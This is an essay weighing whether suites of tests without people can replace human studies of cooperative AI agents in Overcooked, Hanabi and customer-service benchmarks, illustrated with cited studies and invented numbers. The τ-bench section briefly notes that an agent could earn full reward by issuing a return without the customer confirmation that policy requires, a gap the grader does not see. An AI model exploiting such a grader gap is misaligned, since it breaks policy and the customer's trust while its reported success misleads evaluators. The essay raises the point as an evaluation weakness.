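# Whether Tests Without People Can Replace Human Evaluation of Cooperative AI Agents

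## Testing a cooperative agent with and without people

A cooperative AI agent is a program that shares a task with someone else and succeeds or fails together with them. Researchers study such agents in video games, card games and customer service. The direct way to test one is to have people use it, but recruiting and paying people takes time, so researchers often replace the person with another trained agent, a scripted situation, or a model that imitates human behaviour. It is an open question whether a good enough set of these substitutes could make tests with people unnecessary.

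In the cooking game Overcooked, a person and an agent can work together in a small kitchen where the free floor forms a ring around a counter. An agent that learned the game by playing with a copy of itself scores very well with that copy, because both cooks circulate in the same direction. A person has no fixed direction and eventually comes the other way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, observed that the agent and the person then kept colliding until the person gave way. In a smaller kitchen, the same kind of agent always carried its finished soup along one route, even when a person was standing on it and a detour of one extra step was open. These are impressions from watching games, not counts, but participants in a later study noticed the same thing. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee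 and colleagues, 2021) quotes one participant who said that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

### Why an agent has no single score

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself, or with the partner it trained with. It has produced very strong players of Go and other competitive games, but Carroll and colleagues use two tiny games to explain why this success need not carry over to cooperative ones. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and picks a move that guarantees it 3 points. If the human opponent then blunders, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same payoff, and the agent picks the move that leads to 8 points if its partner also chooses well. The partner blunders, and both get 1, the worst result in the game. The agent gains from an opponent's mistake but loses from a partner's,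 and it loses more if its plan left no room for the mistake.

In the ring kitchen, two cooks can fail to coordinate even if neither makes a mistake. Walking clockwise works as well as walking anticlockwise, as long as both cooks go the same way. An arbitrary choice like this, which works only if the partner makes it too, is called a convention. Two copies of one agent automatically share every convention, so we can't tell from a self-play score whether the agent cooperates well or merely follows the same conventions as its copy.

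In symbols, let $J(\pi,\rho)$ be the expected team score when the tested agent $\pi$ plays with partner $\rho$. Self-play measures $J(\pi,\pi)$. Anyone who wants to use the agent needs a different quantity,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim D}\,[\,J(\pi,\rho)\,],$$

the average over a distribution $D$ of partners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clockwise agent earns 200 points with a clockwise partner and 60 with an anticlockwise one. Its self-play score is 200. If half of all partners walk clockwise, its average is 130, and if nine in ten do, it is 186. None of these is the agent's "real" score. Each is correct for its own $D$.

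Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, accordingly keep apart the partners an agent trains with, the partners researchers evaluate it with, and the partners it meets once deployed. A test without people is a bet that the evaluation partners resemble the deployment ones closely enough. (In their own formula Wang and colleagues weight all deployment partners equally. That is convenient, but a real service has more of some customers than of others.)

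### Three settings

Much of the evidence comes from three environments, and they make quite different demands on a partner.

Carroll and colleagues built the research version of Overcooked as a simplification of a commercial video game. Players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns every player 20 points. At each timestep a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them. Scored games in the experiments last 400 timesteps. Players can see the full state of the kitchen, so the difficulty is predicting what the other cook will do next. Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts that pose different coordination problems. Cramped Room makes collisions likely, and Coordination Ring is the kitchen described above. In Asymmetric Advantages, each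 cook is better placed for some jobs than for others. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, players do better if they pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it, but this strategy is easy to miss.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card, or gives a hint. A hint identifies every card of one colour or one rank in another player's hand and uses one of eight shared information tokens. The team regains tokens by discarding cards or completing stacks. If a player plays a card that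 doesn't fit on any stack, the team loses one of its three lives. The team scores one point for each stacked card, up to 25, but scores 0 if it loses all three lives.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify the 25 cards it wants to play. Good players therefore use conventions that give their hints extra meaning. One of the agents that Bard and colleagues trained used colour hints to mark its partner's fourth card as safe to discard. Another, with a similar score, used different colours to indicate which card its partner should play. Each convention works when an agent plays with a copy of itself. If the two agents play together, one can mistake a hint about discarding for an instruction to play, and the team quickly loses lives. The best two-player agents scored 20 or more with copies of themselves, but their scores dropped sharply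 when they played with one another, in some cases to roughly zero.

The third setting is a conversation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service test with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The tested agent has a policy document and a set of software tools for reading and changing a database of orders or reservations. The customer is usually a simulated user, a language model instructed to play the human, and it works from an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, described as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions, but shop policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't have both, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts.

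When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database matches the one correct final state, in which the water bottle is returned and nothing else has changed. It also checks that the agent's messages contain the required facts, in this case the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The reward is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may not mean the conversation was good. An agent could issue the return without asking Mei to confirm it, which breaks the policy, and the database would not show the missing confirmation.

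Because a customer-service agent has to be dependable, τ-bench also reports pass^k, the chance that $k$ separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If $c$ of $n$ attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, and the score is the average over tasks. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts has a pass^1 of 0.75 but a pass^4 of only 15/70, about 0.21. A successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes these as tasks in which the customer can also use tools, much as a caller to technical support has to press buttons on their own phone.

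### Four substitutes for a person

In cross-play, researchers pair the tested agent with agents it has never played with, taken from separate training runs or different training methods. This tests zero-shot coordination, which is cooperation with a new partner without practising together first. A convention that the agent shares only with copies of itself gives it no advantage.

A biased partner has preferences beyond raising the team's score. For example, researchers might train a cook that earns a bonus for handling plates and leaves the onions to others. The partner still earns the ordinary game reward, so that it behaves unusually but doesn't sabotage the work.

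The name and logic of unit tests come from software engineering. The researcher sets up a situation with a known correct behaviour, such as a partner standing still in the only short path to the pot, and records whether the agent passes or fails.

Human proxies are models trained on records of human behaviour, usually by behaviour cloning. This is supervised learning on recorded games, in which the model learns to predict the action a person took in a given situation. In conversational tests, a simulated user plays the same role, but it normally follows written instructions instead of learning from recordings of customers.

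Below, "suite" means a combination of these tests run without live participants. The tests can all run overnight, then run again the next night on a new version of the agent. Strouse and colleagues used tests of this sort as a "cheap proxy" when choosing which agents to test with people.

### What a study with people involves

Their study is fairly typical. They recruited 114 US residents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants read the rules, cooked a practice soup alone, and then played 20 one-minute games with agents from every training method under comparison. The researchers randomised the order of kitchens and partners because people improve with practice, which would otherwise make the later agents look better. The score was the number of soups delivered. After every two games, participants indicated on a five-point scale which of the two partners they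 preferred, and at the end they answered open questions. Sessions lasted 31 minutes on average, and participants earned $4.00 plus a bonus averaging $6.74, or about $1,200 in total. That isn't a large sum for a research group, but it is difficult to repeat the study for every kitchen and every new version of the agent.

Carroll and colleagues gave each of their 60 participants only one type of agent, so experience with one type could not affect how they played with another, but participants also could not compare agents. Testing with people is even harder in Hanabi. Bard and colleagues decided not to measure human performance at all, citing fatigue, the cues people take from a partner's eyes and hesitations, and online players' habit of abandoning a game once a perfect score is no longer possible.

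In τ-bench, people can play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 Prolific participants act out the 165 tasks with one fixed agent, with three participants per task. Participants then answered a questionnaire about whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient and how human-like it was, whether it asked too many questions, and whether they would use it again. Tasks sometimes need to be adapted for people. For the human study in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), researchers rewrote τ²-bench tasks to remove stage directions meant for a language model, such as an order to be "a mysterious person", and let participants behave in their own way.

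A human study also has a partner distribution, which the researchers choose. Zhou and colleagues recruited in the United States, and 89 per cent of their participants gave English as their main language. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) drew participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and divided the Americans by age. Filtering narrows the group further. Carroll and colleagues discarded games in which people did nothing or mostly got in the agent's way, apparently testing where it would break. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to screen out sessions with careless role-play. Both filters are sensible, but they remove some of the people a deployed agent would have to deal with.

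### Three things "standing in" can mean

The claim that a test can replace human evaluation means at least one of three things: that the test predicts the score an agent will get with people, that it ranks several agents in the same order as results with people would, or that it finds the failures people would run into. A test may do one of these well and another badly, as an invented example shows. A team has three agents for one kitchen. In games with people, agent A delivers the most soups, but participants complain that it blocks a doorway.

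| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soups per game with people | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Soups per game in cross-play | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Soups per game with a human proxy | 8.5 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Unit test: partner needs the doorway | fail | pass | pass |

Cross-play ranks the agents in the right order but overstates every score by at least four soups. The human proxy is off by at most 1.5 soups, yet a team that relied on it would pick the wrong agent. Only the unit test reveals the blocked doorway, though used alone it would rank the best agent last. Researchers usually measure rank agreement, the match between two orderings, with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Here it is 1 for cross-play and 0.5 for the proxy.

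Which of the three matters depends on the decision. Choosing between finished agents requires only a ranking. Deciding whether an agent is good enough to release requires a score that is meaningful in absolute terms, and repairing one requires a description of what goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend that benchmark reports show simulated behaviour, task outcomes and user ratings separately, side by side, because a simulator can resemble people on one of these and not on another.

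Ranking looks like the easiest of the three, since a test that inflates every score by the same amount still puts the agents in the right order. But the inflation probably won't be even if one of the agents trained with the same kind of partner that the test uses, and the order could then be wrong.

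## The case that a combined suite can replace people

Nobody appears to have published a defence of the full suite as a replacement for human evaluation. The nearest thing is the set of tests in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026). Its researchers paired their agents with copies of themselves, with other training runs of the same method, with agents from different methods, and with a behaviour-cloned human proxy. They tested with real people as well. Still, separate research groups have argued for parts of the case, and together the parts make an argument like this:

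1. Evaluation with people is expensive, noisy and hard to repeat, and it misses rare failures.
2. Every substitute for a person has a known weakness.
3. The weaknesses differ, so a fault that one test misses will show up in another.
4. Between them, the four tests cover what people do when they work with an agent.
5. Therefore, if an agent passes all four, researchers have checked it wherever a single test would have missed something, and a study with people would not change the verdict.

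The complaints about noise and rare failures come from *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), in which Knott, Carroll and colleagues proposed unit tests for Overcooked agents. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues argue for cheap, repeatable partners, and they built human proxies for Hanabi to provide them. Wang and colleagues list the weaknesses of the usual test partners. None of these researchers concludes that a combined suite can replace people. Wang and colleagues want "a supplement for human evaluation", Dizdarević and colleagues write that the ultimate validation of their proxies requires games with people, and Knott and colleagues warn that an agent with a perfect unit-test score may still not be robust.

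### Cost, noise and repetition

A single human study is affordable. For *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), researchers paid 73 people $11 each to play one short game of Overcooked with each of six kinds of agent. That comes to $803 for 438 games, or about $1.83 a game. But the study provides little information about any one agent, because the researchers had trained eight of each kind and drew one at random for each participant, so each agent played with about nine people. Wang and colleagues ran a larger study with 152 recruits, 145 of whom produced valid data. Each participant played 14 rounds for 58.79 yuan, which yielded 145 games per agent in each of two kitchens.

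Human studies become expensive when researchers repeat them. Repeating the 73-person study every night for a month would cost about $24,000 in payments to participants. It would also require about 2,200 different people, because returning players would have the advantage of practice. Wang and colleagues also object that a long human study can't keep up with an agent that researchers are still changing.

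Noise makes each study less informative. In preliminary games with people, Knott and colleagues found that participants differed so much that it was very hard to extract a signal without huge samples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of two soups, and that the better of two agents delivers half a soup more on average. To detect that difference four times out of five, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs

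$$n \approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{2}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 250$$

games with each agent. A difference of a quarter of a soup takes about 1,000. It helps to have each participant play with both agents, since a slow player is slow with both, but people also vary from one game to the next. Games with artificial partners are noisy too, but a computer can play thousands of them.

Even a large human study is hard to reproduce. Two laboratories following the same protocol will recruit different people, and the one with the higher score may have had better players. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore give every laboratory the same partners. They keep their Hanabi proxies on a server, and a team that registers an evaluation gets one run of 1,000 games. Teams can't download the proxies, so they can't train an agent to suit them. Human studies have no such fixed partners, which makes it hard to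 compare this year's agents with last year's.

### Failures too rare for a study to meet

Knott and colleagues also argue that games with real people don't show how an agent will perform after release. Many realistic tasks include many rare situations that no reasonable sample of games would contain, but that a large user base will eventually run into.

If an agent fails in a fraction $p$ of games, and games are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ games is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 1 per cent and 300 games, this is $0.99^{300}\approx 0.049$. A study of 300 games without a failure therefore shows, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If people then play 100,000 games with the agent, it could still fail in almost 1,000 of them. The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$, so it is about 2 per cent after 145 games without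 a failure and about 4 per cent after 73. Lowering the limit to one failure in 10,000 games would take about 30,000 games without a failure. At $1.83 each, these would cost about $55,000 for one version of one agent, and the result would hold only for people like the participants.

Simulated games are cheap enough to reach such numbers, but unit tests offer a shortcut. The rate of a particular failure is the product of two quantities:

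$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{situation arises}) \times P(\text{agent fails}\mid\text{situation}).$$

Suppose that once in 2,000 games a partner leaves the keyboard while holding the only clean plate, and that the agent then waits forever 80 per cent of the time. This failure would occur once in 2,500 games on average, and a 300-game study would have an 89 per cent chance of missing it. A researcher who sets up the situation directly and runs it 50 times, as Knott and colleagues did with their tests, should see about 40 failures. The test measures only how often the agent fails once the partner has left, so the researcher needs other data, such as recordings of human play, to estimate how often partners leave.

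A suite can also grow over time. Knott and colleagues describe theirs as never final, since researchers can add a test whenever they find or imagine another kind of failure. They can then check every new agent for it, while a new human study would find it again only by luck. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) makes a similar case for trained partners. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to reduce the human work of designing tests, which let them quickly produce about 85 social scenarios. They expected the test partners to improve as learning methods did, because researchers could keep adding better-trained ones.

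### How the substitutes compare

Wang and colleagues use six qualities to rate the partners that researchers test Overcooked agents with. "Deployment" in the last column means that researchers can match the distribution of these partners to that of the partners the agent will meet in use.

| Partner | Repeatable | Cost | Easy to extend to new settings | Unlike training partners | Varied in style and skill | Deployment |
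|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | no | high | not rated | yes | yes | yes |
| Human proxies | yes | medium | weak | yes | no | no |
| Self-play agents | yes | low | strong | no | no | no |
| Agents trained to adapt to partners | yes | low | moderate | no | no | no |
| Hand-written rule-based partners | yes | high | weak | yes | yes | yes |
| Randomly initialised agents | yes | low | strong | yes | no | no |
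| Biased partners, as built by Wang and colleagues | yes | low | strong | yes | yes | yes |

These are judgements rather than measurements, and Wang and colleagues rated their own method best. They concede that the bonuses behind the biases may not fully represent the partners an agent meets in use, and that a designer can hardly list every relevant situation. The final "yes" is therefore better read as "yes, if the designer knows what the partners will be like". If the last row were right without that condition, biased partners would be enough without a combination.

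The other ratings are better supported. Wang and colleagues found that two pools of self-play agents started from different random seeds behaved alike, so an agent trained with one pool has, in effect, already trained with the other. Cross-play between agents trained to adapt has a related flaw, because an agent may be evaluated with some of its own training partners, which inflates its score. Human proxies need recordings of human play, which are scarce and have to be collected again for each new kitchen.

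The comparison doesn't include unit tests. The nearest entry is the rule-based partner, which takes a lot of work because someone has to write its behaviour by hand. Unit tests take similar work, so a full suite would take considerable effort to build. Dizdarević and colleagues trained their two-player proxies on 101,096 human games, so even a test without live participants may depend on a very large number of people. Once the suite is built, testing each further agent takes only computing time.

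### How the weaknesses pair off

The argument for combining the tests is that each one makes up for a particular gap in another:

| Test | What it can expose | What it can miss | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-play | Conventions private to one training run | Trouble with partners unlike the trained agents | Biased partners |
| Biased partners | Trouble with unusual habits and preferences | Habits the designer never thought of | Human proxies |
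| Human proxies | Trouble with ordinary human play | Situations missing from the recordings | Unit tests |
| Unit tests | Failures in rare situations | Situations nobody wrote down | Full games in the other three tests |

Cross-play catches the clockwise cook in the ring-shaped kitchen if some of its partners walk anticlockwise. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) describes the usual measure, the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score, and treats a large gap as a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions. But if every training run settles on clockwise, the gap is small and the cook passes. A biased partner with a bonus for fetching plates may still turn back whenever a plate is closer behind it than ahead, and collide with the cook.

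Researchers who use cross-play agree that it isn't enough on its own. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) warns that cross-play alone isn't a rigorous test when all the partners come from the same algorithm. One remedy is to add 40 partners from four ordinary self-play methods, but the same paper notes that these still can't represent every unfamiliar partner an agent might meet.

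Biased partners widen the range of partners an agent is tested with, but somebody has to choose the biases. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) considered rewarding artificial partners for caution, risk-taking or saving fuel in a spacecraft-landing game, but decided against it, arguing that such rewards build in the designer's own idea of how people vary. Human proxies avoid this problem because their habits come from records of what players did.

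The proxies in turn depend on those records. Knott and colleagues point out that a behaviour-cloned model is human-like only in the kinds of situation it learned from. Once a game drifts away from them, the model's errors compound. A unit test can start the game in an unfamiliar situation, such as one with spare dishes scattered over the counters, which Knott and colleagues say can be enough to make a trained agent fail.

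Their experiments also give some direct evidence that two parts of the suite measure different things. When they started training games from situations taken from human play, the agents generally did better on unit tests, but their average score with a mixed set of human models, half of them behaviour-cloned, stayed the same or fell. A researcher who saw only the average would have dismissed a change that made the agents more robust by the other measure. We can't tell from this comparison which measure is closer to results with people, because it didn't test the agents with people.

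For conversational agents, a small comparison supports replacement more directly. In *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025), a language-model agent collected information from several simulated colleagues, and researchers then replaced some of them with real people. The people wrote slightly longer replies and asked more clarifying questions, and the agent did slightly better with them. The researchers judged the dialogues and outcomes qualitatively similar. This is encouraging, but the comparison covered only one agent and one task, so it can't show that simulated colleagues would rank several agents correctly.

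### The premises that carry the weight

The complaints about human studies are well founded and give reasons to want a replacement, but a test can be cheap, exact and perfectly repeatable and still be wrong about how an agent will do with people. The case for replacing people with the suite depends much more on the claim that the tests' errors differ. Suppose each of the four tests misses 30 per cent of the faults that people would run into. If the misses are independent, a fault escapes the whole suite with probability $0.3^4$, or about 0.8 per cent. If all four tests miss the same faults, the figure is still 30 per cent. The pairings above make it plausible that the errors differ somewhat, but they don't show that the errors are independent.

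The argument also depends on the four tests together covering what people do. A behaviour can enter the suite through trained agents, a designer's list of preferences, an imagined situation or a recording. If people do something that none of these contains, an agent can pass every test without having faced it. Knott and colleagues give a reason to expect such gaps: people often change their behaviour once an agent is in use. Recordings made before release can't contain those changes, and a human study, also done before release, may catch only the earliest ones.

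## The case that people must stay in the evaluation

Two views imply that people must stay in the evaluation. On the filter view, a suite is good for discarding weak agents and working out why they fail, but any claim about how an agent does with people must be checked with people. On the irreplaceability view, some of what researchers want to evaluate exists only in people: their experience of the agent, their trust in it, and how their behaviour changes as they use it. If so, no suite could measure these things, however good.

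The filter view matches what many researchers already do, including Strouse and colleagues when they chose which agents to test with people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, defend a similar division of labour in social science, where some researchers now use language models in place of participants in surveys and experimental games. They consider this useful for exploration, such as spotting a confusing instruction or choosing between study designs. They don't think it can confirm a hypothesis about people, because a model that matches people's responses in one setting may still be systematically wrong in another.

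When a team uses a test suite to choose which agents go on to a human study, the people in the study will probably notice if the suite passed a bad agent, but they can't discover that it rejected a good one, because they never play with it. In the invented kitchen comparison earlier, a team that sent on only the agent that scored highest with the human proxy would never learn that another agent did better with people. It therefore makes sense to send several agents, including one or two that the suite ranked low.

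The irreplaceability view is easiest to see in the measures that researchers report. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* uses two measures of how smoothly a pair works together. One is the number of blocked movements per delivery, which a program can count with any partner. The other, "coordination fluency", comes from participants' ratings on a seven-point scale, so it can't be collected without them. A defender of the suite can reply that a model might predict the ratings. That seems right, but the model would have to learn from ratings that people gave, and someone would have to check its predictions against new ones. The view is weaker on changes in people's behaviour, which can be observed from outside and which a good enough proxy could in principle reproduce. The suite can't measure experience, but whether it can predict what people will report is an empirical question,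 which the filter view also raises.

### Circularity

Researchers can trust a substitute only after comparing it with people, and that comparison covers only the agents they had at the time. To be sure that the substitute still works for a new agent, they would have to test that agent with people, which they hoped to avoid. For cross-play, even the original comparison is often missing. Simmons and colleagues call cross-play the standard stand-in for human teaming, but note that researchers rarely test its rankings directly against people. They plan to make that comparison with 100 participants, each of whom will play their spacecraft-landing game alone and with four types of agent.

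A test suite can have a small average error compared with results from people and still rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose agent $X$ delivers 8 soups with people and agent $Y$ delivers 7, but the suite underrates $X$ by one soup and overrates $Y$ by one. The suite then ranks $Y$ above $X$, even though its average error is zero.

Hullman and colleagues describe the same problem for simulated participants. They cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90 per cent of cases correctly, yet an analysis using its labels was off by roughly 30 per cent because the mistakes were related to the quantity under study. To rule this out, a researcher would have to show that the model's errors leave the final estimate unchanged. They add that a researcher who could be confident of that would no longer need the simulation.

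In a comparison covering 156 psychology and management experiments, language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects found with people. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant with people. Looking only at the successes would have made the models seem reliable. Similarly, researchers who validate a test suite only on agents that work well with people can't tell whether it would flag agents that don't.

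The defender's best reply is that validating a suite on some agents can justify using it on others without repeating the validation for each one. Hullman and colleagues describe a rigorous way to do this, which is to define the full set of cases in advance, choose some at random, and compare the simulation with people on those. A laboratory with 200 agents from five training methods could apply this by testing 30 of them, chosen at random, with people and estimating how far off the suite is for the other 170. This answers the charge of circularity for that set of agents. It gives no guarantee for an agent from a sixth method, and researchers most often want to evaluate new methods.

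The defender can add that the human results are themselves an uncertain standard. Simmons and colleagues repeatedly split a pilot group of 20 players into random halves and measured how differently they played. On a scale where 0 means identical, 95 per cent of the results fell between 0.57 and 3.03. When a suite disagrees with a small human study, the study may therefore be wrong.

### Reaction

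In the formula for an agent's expected score, $D$ was the distribution of partners. A test suite keeps $D$ fixed while the agents change. But people may play differently with different agents, so for human partners the distribution should be written $D_\pi$, to show that it depends on the agent. Knott and colleagues expect people to change their behaviour after an agent is released, and they see a risk in their own method, which starts training games from moments in human-human play. If people get into different situations with an agent than with each other, the method could make the agent robust to the wrong situations.

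Overcooked provides some direct evidence of this. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had 23 people each play 20 games with an agent trained in self-play, while 18 pairs of people played 20 games together. The human pairs improved steadily. The scores of people playing with the agent stayed flat, but they made more and more of the deliveries and seemed less inclined to load onions. McDonald and Gonzalez think people probably kept learning, but that the agent could do so much of the work alone that the learning didn't show in the score. A proxy trained on the human pairs might well have missed this shift in roles. The study was a demonstration of new software and recruited the two groups separately, so it is better evidence that such shifts occur than of how large they are.

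Economic games, in which each player earns money separately, show that people's reactions depend on what the agent does. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025), people's odds of cooperating were about 2.5 times as high with a partner that copied their previous move as with one that chose at random, and the difference grew over the rounds. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes an experiment in which participants knew whether their partner was a machine. They cooperated with fair agents about as much as with people, but less with selfish agents or ones that always cooperated. A researcher therefore can't correct a suite by assuming a fixed drop in cooperation with machines, such as 10 per cent. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, people mostly stopped caring about the machine's payoff when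 no human received the money.

The defender can object that players in these games can gain at a partner's expense, whereas in Overcooked and Hanabi the whole team shares one score. Knowing that a partner is a machine may also matter less than these results suggest. *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks* reports a further 32 groups in which labels showed which players were bots, and found no significant difference in wealth or satisfaction. With so few groups, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

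A more constructive reply is to train proxies on recordings of people playing with agents as well as with each other. The proxies would then reflect how people react to existing agents. But people might react in new ways to a very different agent, so the problem of transfer would remain.

Human studies may not capture slow adaptation either. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 119 participants played one four-minute round with each agent, which leaves little time to develop new habits. *CooT* (2025) gave people more time, with 32 rounds in four blocks. Simmons and colleagues limit their work to first encounters, where slow adaptation matters much less.

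### Variety

A test suite fitted to one population may fail for another. *Lost in Simulation* reports that in customer service, simulated users matched speakers of some English dialects less well than others.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 from an earlier study in the United States. In one of the games, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each side or pass the choice to the second player, who picks either 70 points each or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first. Participants in the United States cooperated less with an AI agent than with a person, while participants in Japan cooperated equally with both. This difference could be completely absent from recordings of human play.

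Yet people cooperate with each other at similar rates in the United States and Japan, according to earlier research that Karpus and colleagues review. A proxy trained on games between Americans could therefore look accurate when researchers compare it with games between Japanese players, but still be wrong about how one of the two groups would treat an AI partner. The players in these games could profit by not cooperating, so it remains open whether the countries differ as much when the score is shared.

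Defenders of tests without people reply that human studies have the same weakness. *CooT* used 36 participants and one kitchen. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) used 40 people from Prolific and two kitchens, and *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports results from 66 people. If a group makes up 5 per cent of future users, a random sample of 36 will contain fewer than two of its members on average and has a $0.95^{36}\approx 16$ per cent chance of containing none. People who volunteer for paid studies online also aren't a random sample of users.

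A test suite can permanently keep a proxy for every group of people once someone has recorded people from each group. The argument from variety therefore counts against narrow samples in both suites and human studies. It supports a new human study mainly when that study recruits people whom the suite's makers left out.

### Unknown failures

Designers can write tests only for situations they think of. Knott and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by watching their agents play and then joining in themselves, deliberately behaving in ways that would be unusual for a person. People were therefore already part of the evaluation, as testers if not as participants. The team also left out situations in which the right behaviour was unclear. These were fairly rare, but an agent could annoy its partner in one without affecting its test results.

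Automating the search for failures is difficult in a cooperative game. A program with free control of the partner could make it block the serving area, so every agent would score zero and researchers would learn nothing about any of them. If researchers restrict the program, they have to decide which partner behaviour counts as reasonable, and they again rely on their own imagination.

A large medical study shows how common an unforeseen failure can be. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to assess written medical scenarios, some with help from one of three language models. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and did worse than a control group using their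 usual methods, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

Bean and colleagues then read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the person's opening message left out information the model needed. One person seemed to withhold details deliberately to test the model. People also failed to pick up good suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but participants included one in their final answers far less often. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated ones, the results were better and only weakly related to those with people.

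The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The result still counts against using a simulated patient as the only check. It counts less against a full suite of tests, because Bean and colleagues didn't test one and a designer could include a biased partner that withholds symptoms. However, a designer might not think of that partner before reading the conversations.

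The defender can also reply that human studies miss failures, as the earlier calculation for rare ones showed. But even a small study is likely to catch a common failure. If something goes wrong in half of all sessions, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of five participants will encounter it. If it goes wrong in one session in ten, the chance is 96 per cent with 30 participants. Small human studies are therefore a good way to find common problems that nobody thought of. This is probably the best argument for the filter view, since researchers can turn the problems participants reveal into permanent tests.

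### The points in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

1. Do agents that work well with unfamiliar trained agents also work well with people?
2. Do partners with built-in preferences behave in the ways people do, or only in ways that their designers thought of?
3. Do hand-written unit tests catch the failures that people run into?
4. Do proxies trained on human play still behave like people when they meet an unfamiliar agent?
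5. Can a language model play a customer well enough to show how an agent would do with real ones?
6. Do the tests rank agents in the same order as people do, and does the agreement hold for new kinds of agent?
7. How much of what people care about is missing from the team's score, and can a suite predict it?
8. Do the tests make different mistakes, so that a combination catches what each one misses, and how much human data does the combination still need?

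## Whether success with other trained agents carries over to people

In the usual form of cross-play, researchers train agents several times with the same method, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. In a two-player game, each run produces a first player and a second player. The researchers pair every first player with every second player and record each pair's average score in a grid.

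Let $M_{ij}$ be the average score when the first player comes from run $i$ and the second from run $j$. With $S$ runs, the self-play and cross-play scores are

$$\text{SP}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} M_{ii},\qquad \text{XP}=\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} M_{ij}.$$

SP is the average of the diagonal, where the players trained together, and XP is the average of everything else. Here is an invented grid for the ring-shaped kitchen, in which runs 1 and 2 learned to walk clockwise and run 3 learned to walk anticlockwise:

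| First player | Second player from run 1 | Second player from run 2 | Second player from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From run 1 | 200 | 190 | 50 |
| From run 2 | 180 | 196 | 60 |
| From run 3 | 55 | 65 | 204 |

The self-play score is 200 and the average cross-play score is 100, a gap of 100, but no pair scored close to 100. Pairs that walk the same way score about as well as training partners, and the other pairs do badly. Three runs are also too few, because if each run settles on one of two directions at random, all three match one time in four and the gap disappears. With eight runs, that happens one time in 128.

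Real gaps can be larger. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* includes a task in which four agents must each reach a different one of four goals. There are 24 ways to share out the goals, and ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with their training partners but only 77 with agents from other runs. The same paper also shows why the gap alone is a poor guide. These are its results for Counter Circuit, the Overcooked kitchen where passing onions across the counter pays off:

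| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 158 | 32 | 126 |
| Population that earns a bonus for varied behaviour | 87 | 83 | 4 |
| State blocking (partners pay a penalty near chosen game states) | 246 | 168 | 78 |

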